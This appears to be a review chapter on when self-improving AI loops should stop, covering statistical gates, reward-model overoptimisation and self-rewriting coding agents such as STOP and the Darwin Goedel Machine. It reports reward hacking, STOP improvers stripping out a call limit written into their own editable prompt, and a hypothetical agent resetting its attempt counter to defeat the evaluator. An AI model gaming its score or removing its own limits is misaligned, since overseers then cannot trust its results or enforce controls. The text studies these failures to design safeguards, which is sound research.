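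The budget stops the loop only if the evidence per attempt stays limited. A loop can continue if it uses larger samples for later attempts, and the samples can grow slowly. In the one-point example, the thousandth attempt needs about 577,000 paired tests, less than twice as many as the tenth. The designers could also reset the budget, but they would lose the lifetime guarantee.

### Gates for language-model agents

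In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) builds this kind of gate into a system for coding agents. The language model stays fixed while the system edits parts of its harness, such as its instructions and step limit. The gate takes the measured gain from an edit and subtracts a margin for chance and a correction for how far the edit shifts the distribution of results. Sengupta divides the error budget so that it never runs out, even though the number of edits isn't fixed in advance.

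The statistical components have published guarantees, but Sengupta leaves open whether the combination is safe when the system itself produces the proposals and much of the data. The gate also accepts an edit with a negative corrected gain if the loss is within a small tolerance. Wu and colleagues warn that such tolerances can let losses accumulate. With a tolerance of one point, for example, fifty accepted edits could add up to a fifty-point loss.

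In practice, the gate was too slow and too strict. A round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other scheduled components combined, so Sengupta switched it off in the full experiments. When Sengupta ran the gate without the other components, it accepted no edits. The agent in that run still resolved 36 of 52 software issues, more than any other configuration tested on that model. A control run of the same configuration had resolved 29, and Sengupta attributes the 36 to luck. A loop with a target of 35 would have reported success even though the agent had not changed.

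A change that fixes old failures may also break things that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, therefore measure the two effects separately. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate, L the contribution that previously failed tasks make to the gain in overall score, and D the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks the incumbent handled correctly. Then

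overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D

If the incumbent fails 10% of tasks, and L is 5 points and D is 3 points, then the overall gain is at least 5 − 0.9 × 3 = 2.3 points. The gate estimates these quantities from a sample and accepts a change only if the guaranteed gain is still positive after allowing for estimation error. Cai and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gains add up over a run, with a limit on the total probability of error.

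Their result lets designers tie the gate to a target score. Suppose the target is 95% and the designers are sure that the agent's true score starts at 70% or more. They can then halt the loop once the guaranteed gains total 25 points. The agent would probably overshoot the target, because its true gains are likely to exceed the guaranteed ones. If every accepted change must have a guaranteed gain of at least one point, the loop can accept at most 30 changes, since no score can exceed 100%.

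However, the gate can stop the agent short of its target because it treats the whole permitted change on previously successful tasks as a possible loss. Suppose the designers permit an average change of 5 points and the estimation errors total 2 points. Once the agent succeeds on about 93.3% of tasks, even fixing every remaining failure would not outweigh the possible loss. An agent at 94% would never reach 95%, even if it found a change that fixed some failures and broke nothing. Cai and colleagues give a second rule that measures each candidate's actual losses, so it can go beyond this ceiling. But they also prove that, in the worst case, the amount of testing needed to confirm further improvement grows without limit as the agent approaches a perfect score.

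When the gate was tested on data science programming problems, only two of 288 proposed changes to the harness passed. In a later evaluation on separate tasks, 26% to 39% of the changes appeared to meet the same requirements, depending on the method that generated them. One rejected change gained an estimated 14.6 points from previously failed tasks, but with only 48 validation tasks, the lower bound on that gain was 3.8 points, below the 5 the gate required. Further runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the later tasks. A rule that ends the loop after a series of rejections might therefore stop it while good changes are still available, because the test is too small to detect them.

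### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees apply to the average score on a fixed distribution of tasks. If the company releases a new product and its customers start reporting different bugs, the old test results may no longer apply. A change can also raise the average by a point and still cause the system to delete a customer's data once in every 10,000 repairs, so the company would need a constraint rule as well. An error budget also can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

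The system must also be unable to change its evaluator. Wu and colleagues put the scoring rule, access to the confirmation data, the test's code and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that candidates can't rewrite or bypass. The attempt counter needs the same protection. If the coding agent could reset it to 1 before every test, each attempt would get the full first allowance of 2.5%, and after 100 independent tests of useless changes, the chance of at least one error could be about 92% instead of 5%.

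*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) follows this principle. The agent can't modify any of the safeguards, which include isolated test environments and a check that rejects edits to anything except the harness. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) instead permits edits to a local evaluator when its results diverge from a real-world evaluator's, though under different rules from other edits. This could help if the local evaluator is faulty, but it means the real-world evaluator needs protection instead.

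A change to the evaluator can't go through the usual gate, because the gate compares two versions on one fixed score. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any such change and a consistent account of the error budget. If the company discovers that its 95% test is faulty, somebody outside the loop has to approve the replacement and decide which earlier results still count.

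## Stopping before a proxy score misleads

A score may measure the wrong thing even when luck plays no part. Past some point, changes that raise the score may lower the system's true quality. A company that sets its target score beyond that point will report success even though its system has become worse.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Its usual form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with exams. Students who know more tend to get better marks, but a student who wants the marks badly enough may cheat, which raises the marks without increasing knowledge. A constructed sequence of updates can produce the same effect by exploiting a test's time limit. Experiments show that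 the effect also occurs with ordinary learned scores, though not always.

### Exaggerated scores and harmful ones

Suppose the company has too few engineers to judge every repair the coding agent makes, so it trains a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two repairs an engineer would prefer. The loop then optimizes for the reward model's score.

If the score is true quality plus random noise, a high score exaggerates quality, but a higher score still means higher quality on average. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate that if true quality X and noise Z are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of score adds an average of Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of true quality. If the variances are equal and the average version has a true quality of 70, versions that score 90 have an average true quality of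 80, so a company that wants 80 can set its target score at 90.

No such correction works when the errors grow as the agent's behaviour becomes less like the examples the reward model learned from. For example, engineers might prefer the longer of two explanations in nearly every training example because the short ones leave things out. The reward model would then give high scores to length itself, and an agent that kept raising its score would eventually write explanations longer than anyone wants to read. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes a general pattern in which strong optimisation pushes a system towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

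A proxy can be wrong without doing any harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score which is always 10 points too high still ranks every output correctly, so the highest-scoring output is still the best one. Errors matter only if optimisation favours the outputs that have them. In one case the paper cites, a prompt edit raised the score for a model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected vocabulary, but the model got no better at identifying defects precisely.

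### The curve for choosing the best of n

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, were the first to carefully measure how true quality changes as a proxy score rises. In their simplest experiment, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. This resembles one round of a loop that proposes n edits and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Measuring true quality would have required human judgments of a huge number of answers, so "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with six billion parameters (weights) as a "gold standard" in place of people. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and 90% of the comparisons served as training data for smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters. The smaller models then picked answers, and the large model checked their picks.

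They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected answers differ in distribution from the model's usual ones. For the best of n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 for n = 1,000 and 3.2 for n = 60,000. The curve that fitted the gold-standard score was

R = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate at which true quality rises, and β determines how soon it starts to fall. The formula, chosen from results up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

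As an invented example, let α = 1 and β = 0.1, and let the proxy score equal d. True quality is measured relative to the original system, so 0 means no improvement.

| Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

A loop with a target of 8 ends with a system no better than the one it had at 2. With a target of 10, all its work is wasted. A no-progress rule wouldn't help, because the proxy score never stops rising.

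True quality peaks at d = α/(2β), so designers who knew α and β could stop there. Underestimating β loses a larger share of the achievable quality than overestimating it by the same factor. Suppose α is 1 and designers stop at d = 5 because they believe β is 0.1. If β is really 0.05, they reach a true quality of 3.75 out of a possible 5. If it is really 0.2, they gain no true quality at all. Designers who are unsure of β should therefore prefer to stop early.

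Picking the best of n would take about 200 billion answers to reach d = 5. Reinforcement learning, in which each training step starts from the result of the last, moves away from the original model much faster, and most self-improvement loops also build on their own results. But Gao and colleagues warn against comparing distances between methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same gain and followed a different curve, R = d(α − β ln d), so a safe distance for one method may be wrong for another.

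Their models were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They caution that the curves may not hold for systems that can, which seriously limits how useful the curves are for a system that is becoming more capable.

### Stopping by angle

Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that requires only a bound on how much the proxy differs from the true reward, with no need to fit a curve.

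They study reinforcement learning in small environments, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. They describe a policy π by its occupancy measure η, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action and summing gives the policy's expected total reward, J. Each reward function is therefore a direction in the space of these lists, and J rises fastest when η moves in that direction. The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree. At an angle of zero, both rewards give the same ranking of policies.

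At first, training can move the policy straight in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. But action frequencies can't be negative, and the environment limits which combinations of them are possible, so the policy eventually reaches a boundary and has to turn and move along it. The proxy then rises more slowly. Each new boundary turns the policy again, and after one of these turns the true reward may start to fall.

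Let R₁ be the proxy and θ the largest angle that the designers think possible between it and the true reward. The rule, from Corollary 1 of the paper, is to stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

[J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)] / ‖η(πᵢ₊₁) − η(πᵢ)‖ < sin θ × ‖MR₁‖

The left-hand side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance in the next step. M removes the part of the proxy that no change of policy can affect, so ‖MR₁‖ is the gain per unit of distance when the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction. With θ = 30°, for example, training stops once the proxy is rising at less than half its maximum rate.

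The sine comes from the following argument:

1. If the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at cos φ times its maximum rate.
2. The true reward's direction could be up to θ further away, so it could make an angle of φ + θ with the step.
3. A step at more than 90° to the true reward's direction lowers the true reward.
4. So the step is risky if φ > 90° − θ, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ.

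Here is a path with two bends, again with θ = 30° and with both rewards scaled to a maximum rate of 1.

| Part of the path | Angle to the proxy | Proxy gain per unit | Possible true gain per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any boundary | 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 to 1.00 |
| Along the first boundary | 50° | 0.64 | 0.17 to 0.94 |
| Along the second boundary | 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 to 0.77 |

The rule stops training before the last part, where the true reward might fall. If the reward would instead have risen quite fast there, stopping gives up that gain.

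To find out how common the problem is, Karwowski and colleagues generated mazes, cliff-edge grids, decision trees and random environments, with random true rewards and proxies at various angles to them. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points, so Goodhart's law is common in these environments but far from universal. The stopping rule prevented the drop in every case.

However, early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment, compared with training on the proxy to the end. Losses were smallest in random environments, where the median was close to zero, and largest in cliff-edge grids. Some runs lost all of the true reward, while others gained because unrestricted training would have gone far past the peak. The losses tended to be smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding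 a drop in true reward is essential, which seems right, since no drop would have occurred in four out of five cases.

The angle rule doesn't aim at a chosen level of quality, so the company could combine it with a target and stop at whichever comes first. If the rule stops the coding agent at 85%, the proxy isn't good enough to take it safely to 95%, and the company needs a better one. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their condition this way, to find out when more information about the true reward is needed.

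The proof also assumes fixed sets of states and actions. A coding agent that writes itself a new tool gains new actions, and a bound on θ that held for its old actions may not hold for the new ones.

### Estimating an error that nobody can see

The designers have to supply the angle θ, but if they knew the true reward well enough to calculate it, they would hardly need a proxy. If their bound on θ is too high, training stops earlier than necessary, and if it is too low, the rule may in the worst case allow as much damage as having no rule. Karwowski and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be immune to this kind of failure, so the designers can't avoid this problem by choosing a perfectly safe one.

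They suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind the proxy, or from a limited number of expensive expert judgments. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use expensive judgments to find the stopping point directly. They prove that, for a class of methods that includes picking the best of n answers, true quality can change direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger, so if it rises and then falls, there is only one peak to find.

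Suppose a reward model ranks answers correctly, except that the top tenth exploit its mistakes and are worthless. Every other answer has a true quality equal to its position in the ranking, from 0 to 0.9. If we sample n answers and pick the one the model ranks highest, its expected quality is n/(n + 1) × 0.9ⁿ⁺¹.

| Answers sampled | Expected true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
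| 50 | less than 0.01 |

Almost any set of 50 answers contains a worthless one with a top score, so the reward model nearly always picks it. The best choice is n = 3. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this number from a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true one. It solves

∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where u is an answer's position in the proxy's ranking and r(u) is its true quality. In the example, the solution is about 2.6, which rounds to 3.

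In one experiment, the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Adjusting how strongly the selection followed the proxy still raised true quality by 10% over ordinary best-of-n, from about n = 50. In some other runs, the proxy was misleading from the start, and the best policy was to ignore it.

HedgeTune needs true scores only once, because the model that writes the answers stays the same. A self-improving agent keeps changing, so its designers would have to repeat the calibration, probably after every substantial update. They should also be wary of stopping at the first decline they measure, because true quality might fall before it rises.

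A company can also monitor the proxy while the loop runs. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, uses the correlation between proxy and true rewards over a moving window of recent results. The correlation should stay near 1, and a drift towards 0 or below is a sign that the proxy has stopped tracking quality. This warning comes late. On the invented curve, the correlation reaches zero only when the peak is in the middle of the window, so the loop has run half a window too far. The delay matters little if the company has saved the earlier versions and can restore the best one.

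*Better Call Reward* also defines a "regret gap", the rise in the proxy minus a multiple of the rise in the true reward. It fits the multiple to the first tenth of the run, assuming that the two rewards rise together during that time, so the measure would be unreliable if the proxy misled from the beginning. Both measures also need true scores throughout the run. Detecting a one-point fall in true quality can take thousands of paired tests, just as detecting a one-point gain can.

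### Evaluators outside the loop

When true scores are hard to obtain, designers can keep a second evaluator that the loop never optimises against. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting a high reward-model score without held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

Using another language model as the judge is cheaper, but that judge is also a proxy and may reward fluent writing over results. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) measures this problem with a false-pass rate, the share of failed attempts that the judge passes. To reduce that rate, it builds the judge's criteria from attempts with known outcomes. For the coding agent, the company could give the judge 200 repairs that engineers know to be faulty. If the judge approves 30 of them, its false-pass rate is 15%. The company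 should repeat the check with newer repairs as the agent changes.

The company must also keep the judge out of the improvement loop. If it uses the judge to choose between proposed edits, the system will be optimized for the judge's score too. Even if the judge only decides when to stop, it has some influence on which version is kept, but far less than if it scored every proposal.

Human judgments have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. Their experiments couldn't detect this kind of error, because the researchers treated the gold-standard model as correct by definition.

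Designers can also collect fresh human feedback and use it to train a new reward model on the system's current behaviour. Gao and colleagues analyse this for reinforcement learning, assuming that α and β stay the same and that distances add up from round to round. Under the same assumptions, four rounds of distance 2 on the invented curve would each gain 1.6, for a total of 6.4, whereas going straight to 8 with one reward model gains only 1.6. The assumptions are untested, but if they hold, updating the proxy may help more than choosing exactly when to stop.

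### Limiting how far the system moves

If a proxy is reliable only for familiar behaviour, designers can discourage the system from straying from that behaviour. The standard method in reinforcement learning is to subtract from the proxy score a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Improvement ended sooner, but true quality at any given KL divergence was no higher than without the penalty.

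Another precaution is to use several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this in the same kind of artificial setting that Gao and colleagues used. An answer that exploits one model's mistake may get a low score from another, so a stopping rule can count only the lowest score. This works less well if all the models learned from the same data and make the same mistake.

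Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise individual answers for being unusual. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its prediction error on a new answer, α(x, y), shows how unfamiliar the answer is, and the adjusted score is

proxy score − λ × α(x, y)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested this with a language model of three billion parameters on three sets of reasoning problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples and at 512 samples.

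| Problems | Reward model alone | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, falling to 71.5 | 82.6, falling to 81.1 | 81.3, falling to 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, falling to 8.5 | 12.3, falling to 10.1 | 13.6, falling to 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, falling to 1.7 | 18.5, falling to 11.0 | 22.9, falling to 22.1 |

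Without the penalty, the model lost nearly all of its ability to find the right answer on BigBench-Hard as it took more samples. The penalty made the decline smaller on every set. But on the two harder sets, the best method was to ignore the reward model and choose the most typical answer, which is stronger evidence that the reward model was poor than that the penalty is good.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a system should move given the amount of data behind its proxy. They model the problem as choosing among answers whose true qualities are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, p the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K the permitted KL divergence, then the expected gain in true quality is at most

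σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 7.6, so the gain can't exceed 3.9σ. Allowing a divergence above 7.6 doesn't raise this limit and only adds opportunities to exploit the proxy. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 27%.

The test of this prediction used a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The highest true quality reached grew roughly with √(ln M), much as the theory predicts, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M). The result is useful because designers know M, whereas they don't know θ. They don't know p either, so they can use the formula to decide how slowly to extend the limit as they collect data, but not where to set it at first.

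The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found in 2022 thus persists in more recent language models. It also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found it in methods that train directly on people's preferences. Still, the models that wrote the answers in the experiments by Khalaf, Yu, Aouad and their colleagues had at most four billion parameters, and none was improving itself.

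Greater capability may make a fixed proxy more dangerous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximising a proxy unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves what it calls Goldilocks' law, that under certain conditions even a proxy with little information can lead to improvement if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A proxy that is safe for version 1 of the coding agent could therefore be unsafe for version 50. Gao and colleagues did not find that greater capability made the proxy more dangerous when they compared two sizes of language model. The true scores of both peaked at almost the same distance, but two sizes are too few to settle the question.

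All these limits conflict to some extent with the purpose of self-improvement. A much better search tool might lead to repairs unlike any the agent has made before, and a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour would penalise those repairs. A loop can also avoid exploiting its score by changing nothing. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) describes a self-evolving agent whose optimiser accepted no changes on WebShop, a simulated online shop with the more exploitable of the paper's two reward signals. The paper treats this as a genuine null result and preferable to a strategy that merely fits the reward, but an optimiser too weak to find a good change would also have accepted nothing.

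## Coding agents that rewrite their own tools

The best-known coding agents that rewrite themselves stop after a number of rounds that their designers choose in advance. Some newer systems add other rules, but there is little published evidence on how well those rules work.

### STOP

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, described an early system of this kind. Its central part is an improver, a program that takes a piece of code and a way to score it, and tries to return better code. The loop runs as follows:

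1. The researchers write a simple first improver. It asks GPT-4 for several better versions of whatever code it receives, scores them and returns the best.
2. The loop gives the improver its own code to improve.
3. To score a candidate improver, the loop runs it on a set of practice tasks and averages the scores of the solutions it returns.
4. The candidate that comes back becomes the new improver, and the loop returns to step 2.
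5. After T rounds, the loop ends and returns the latest improver.

Only the improver's code changes, while GPT-4's weights stay fixed. The researchers set the number of rounds, T, according to their available computing resources, not a quality target. The outer loop adopts whatever the current improver returns without checking whether it is better, so one bad round can make later ones worse.

Whether more rounds helped depended on the model. In the main task, a program must predict whether a hidden subset of the digits in a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, after learning from examples that include a few wrong labels. With GPT-4, the average score on new instances rose over the first three rounds. With GPT-3.5 it fell, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. Nothing in the loop distinguished improvement from decline.

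With GPT-4, an improver from the fourth round beat the original on all five new tasks that Zelikman and colleagues tried. It scored 75.1% on finding values that satisfy a logical formula, compared with 21.2% for the original, but led by only 1.5 points on another task.

GPT-4 also wrote a stopping rule into one improver from the tenth round, which allows at most three attempts without improvement. The rule ends the improver's search for better code but does not affect T.

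The researchers limited how often an improver could call the model, at first by writing the limit into the original improver's prompt, which was part of the editable code. Later versions often removed it as a simplification. When nothing else enforced the limit, programs that ignored it scored better, so the loop selected them. T didn't have this problem because it was part of the outer loop, which the improver couldn't rewrite.

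### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps one improver at a time. The system that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Darwin Gödel Machine* keeps an archive of many agents, and it relies on test results where Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required a proof:

1. The archive starts with a single, simple coding agent, whose language model stays fixed throughout.
2. The loop picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
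3. The parent studies the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature for itself and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The loop tests the new agent on programming tasks.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.
6. After 80 rounds, each of which produces one new agent, the run ends.

The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. The new features included more precise file editing and a step in which a model picks the best of several attempted solutions. These results relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which are now old language models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

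One threshold in the paper triggered more testing but did not end the run. An agent that solved more than 40% of a first set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive went on to a test of 200 tasks.

A target score might have stopped the search too early on Polyglot. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but only 30.7% on the full benchmark, whereas the original agent had scored about 14% on both. A loop set to stop at 35% on those 50 tasks would have stopped with an agent that scored well below 35% on the full benchmark.

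Stopping at the first decline in score would have missed the best SWE-bench agent, because two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. The run ended at its 80-round limit with no known plateau, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains. A single run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks.

The agents can't change the program that manages the archive and picks the parents. The paper suggests that future systems could include an unmodifiable part able to evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. A stopping rule in that part could depend on quality, and the system couldn't edit the rule.

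### Loops that rewrite how they improve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can't edit the human-written procedure that turns test records into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts this procedure into the editable program, so the system can change how it improves itself.

These runs also end on a budget, which was 80 rounds on Polyglot and 100 on a pair of other tasks: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions for a simulated robot. Median accuracy on the paper decisions rose from 0% to 71%, though it started at 0% because the original agent gave its answers in the wrong format. The system receives the number of rounds remaining, so it can plan for the end of the run. In STOP, some of the improvers that GPT-4 wrote used this kind of information to explore more cautiously as their budget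 ran down.

In a further experiment, the same number of rounds produced very different amounts of improvement in grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With the original improvement procedure, the median gain after 50 rounds was zero. A system that had already improved itself on the other tasks made a substantial gain in 50 rounds, nearly all of it due to its better improvement procedure. A limit on rounds that was safe for the first system might therefore be too high for the second. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that such improvement is unbounded or accelerates by itself, since the language model, the tasks and the evaluation all stayed fixed.

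Few designers of these systems look for a stopping point. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the challenge of controlling open-ended agents as keeping them from degenerating and ensuring they continue to improve.

Some agents don't improve themselves in separate rounds. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a software issue. Such an agent has no natural pause for testing one version against another, so a limit on the time or cost of fixing each issue is probably easier to apply than a quality target.

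*Dalek* (Xie, 2026) proposes a self-modifying machine in which every change to its structure goes through a declared interface. Overseers can authorise, audit or stop changes at that interface, though the machine's records don't cover a component's direct access to files or the network. The interface would help enforce a stopping rule, but a designer would still have to choose the rule.

### Frozen weights and growing tools

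All these systems leave the language model's weights unchanged. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* argues that fixing the weights is a weaker guarantee of leveling off than it seems. The paper separates the weights, W, from the scaffold (or harness), C.

Let V be the quality of the agent's work, and suppose it can never exceed a ceiling B. If round t raises the expected quality by at least ηₜ, then

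η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V(start)

An agent that starts at 70% with a ceiling of 100% can gain at most 30 points, however long it runs, so its gains must shrink towards zero.

A no-progress rule with a minimum gain always ends a loop that uses a fixed percentage score. Suppose the loop ends after three consecutive rounds that each raise the best score by less than two points. At most 15 rounds can gain two points or more, and at most two rounds with smaller gains can come directly before each of these. Three rounds with smaller gains then end the loop, so it runs for at most 15 × 3 + 3 = 48 rounds.

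It is harder to determine where the loop levels off. If the agent can only reach a fixed set of edits, the best of those edits limit how much it can improve. The paper's hypothesis is that an agent can enlarge this set by rewriting its scaffold, even though its weights never change.

Its example is an agent whose repairs keep failing because a test sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the repair. The agent writes a small script that isolates the test and keeps it for later rounds. It can then check repairs it previously couldn't confirm, so its progress may resume. A no-progress rule might have ended the loop just before the agent wrote the script. Nobody ran this example as an experiment.

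The paper also assumes that the weights impose a ceiling, V\*(W), on what any scaffold can achieve. If so, improvement must eventually end when the weights are frozen, but it could come in jumps until then. The paper doesn't measure whether either assumption holds. It cites an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This method beat less flexible procedures with a strong model and lost to them with a weaker one, which fits the idea that the model limits how much a better scaffold can help.

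The paper's own, narrower main experiment gave Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 four rounds each to fix 55 software issues, with five runs per issue and three kinds of feedback between rounds. For Sonnet, the average gain in the share of tests passed fell from 15.6 percentage points in the second round to 6.8 in the third and 2.9 in the fourth. For Haiku, it fell from 9.7 to 3.6 and then 3.3. At most 2.9% of the later rounds made a solution worse.

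These gains shrink as the theorem predicts, but there are two other possible causes. Solved issues count as zero gain in later rounds, so the average falls as the easier issues drop out. The loop also stopped working on an issue as soon as the tests passed, so the effect of further rounds on those solutions is unknown. More importantly, because the agents revised repairs with a fixed set of tools, the experiment can't show whether new tools would raise the limit on how well the agents perform.

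A second data set has a similar weakness. In 70% of the AI-assisted programming sessions with more than one commit (a saved batch of changes), the changes got smaller as the session went on. But 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools show the same pattern, so this may just be how people and machines edit code.

The paper proposes settling the question by holding the model fixed and adding capabilities one at a time: first running tests, then searching code, then writing tools that persist between rounds. All rounds would run, even after a success. If the set of solvable tasks doesn't grow as the tools improve, the hypothesis is wrong.

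The experiment also shows how a target rule can fail when the test is unreliable. Before the main runs, the researchers tried their scoring program on 50 repairs they knew were correct, and it rejected 23. A loop that stopped only when the program accepted a repair could have kept revising correct solutions until its budget ran out. When the tests are reliable, the paper recommends stopping as soon as they pass, because an agent told to keep improving may break a solution that already works.

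### SAHOO

The most elaborate set of stopping rules comes from Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*. Their loop changes less than the others do. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, answers a problem, receives a prompt based on an evaluation of its answer, and tries again, for up to 20 cycles. The process is supposed to halt as soon as any of these conditions holds:

- quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row
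- the estimated risk of regression exceeds a threshold
- an answer satisfies none of the constraints
- a measure of drift exceeds a threshold
- the maximum number of cycles is reached

The first of the five stopping rules is a no-progress rule, the last is a budget, and the other three are meant to catch damage; none is a quality target.

The drift measure, called the Goal Drift Index, compares the current answer with the first one. It is a weighted sum of four components.

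| Component | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.38 | Change in meaning, calculated from numerical representations of the two answers |
| Distributional | 0.29 | How far recent answers have moved as a group |
| Structural | 0.21 | Change in length, layout, lists and code blocks |
| Lexical | 0.12 | Change in how often each word appears |

If the components are 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 in that order, the index is 0.076 + 0.087 + 0.168 + 0.06 = 0.391, which is below the threshold of 0.44. The index measures less than its name implies. Replacing a wrong one-line answer with a correct worked solution changes the answer's structure, words and perhaps meaning, although the goal is the same. One wrong digit can make a solution incorrect but barely change the index.

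Constraints are requirements such as valid Python code or no invented facts, and the constraint score is the fraction of them that an answer satisfies. The process halts when this score is zero, which Sahoo and colleagues call a hard rule. But an answer that violates four of five constraints scores 0.2, so the process continues. It only adds the violations to the next prompt, with a request to fix them.

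Regression risk is the probability that quality falls more than δ below the best earlier quality:

R = Pr(Q < Q_max − δ | earlier scores)

To estimate this risk, the system fits a straight line to the earlier scores, predicts the next one and assumes normally distributed errors. Suppose the best score so far is 0.80, δ is 0.05, the predicted score is 0.78 and the standard deviation is 0.04. The risk is then the chance that the next score falls below 0.75. That is 0.75 standard deviations under the prediction, so the risk is about 23%. A persistent downward trend raises the estimate. With the paper's risk threshold of 0.803, the process in this example would halt only if the predicted score fell to about 0.716.

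The evaluation used 63 problems from each of three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA (resisting common misconceptions) | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 98.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 100% |

All 170 constraint violations came from the truthfulness problems, and more than half were fabrications. Sahoo and colleagues suggest a limit of five to seven cycles because the early cycles brought most of the valuable gains.

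The results support the claim that quality rose while measured drift stayed moderate. They don't show that the safeguards contributed to this, because there was no comparison with an unprotected loop. The paper's claim that such a loop would probably have drifted more is an assumption.

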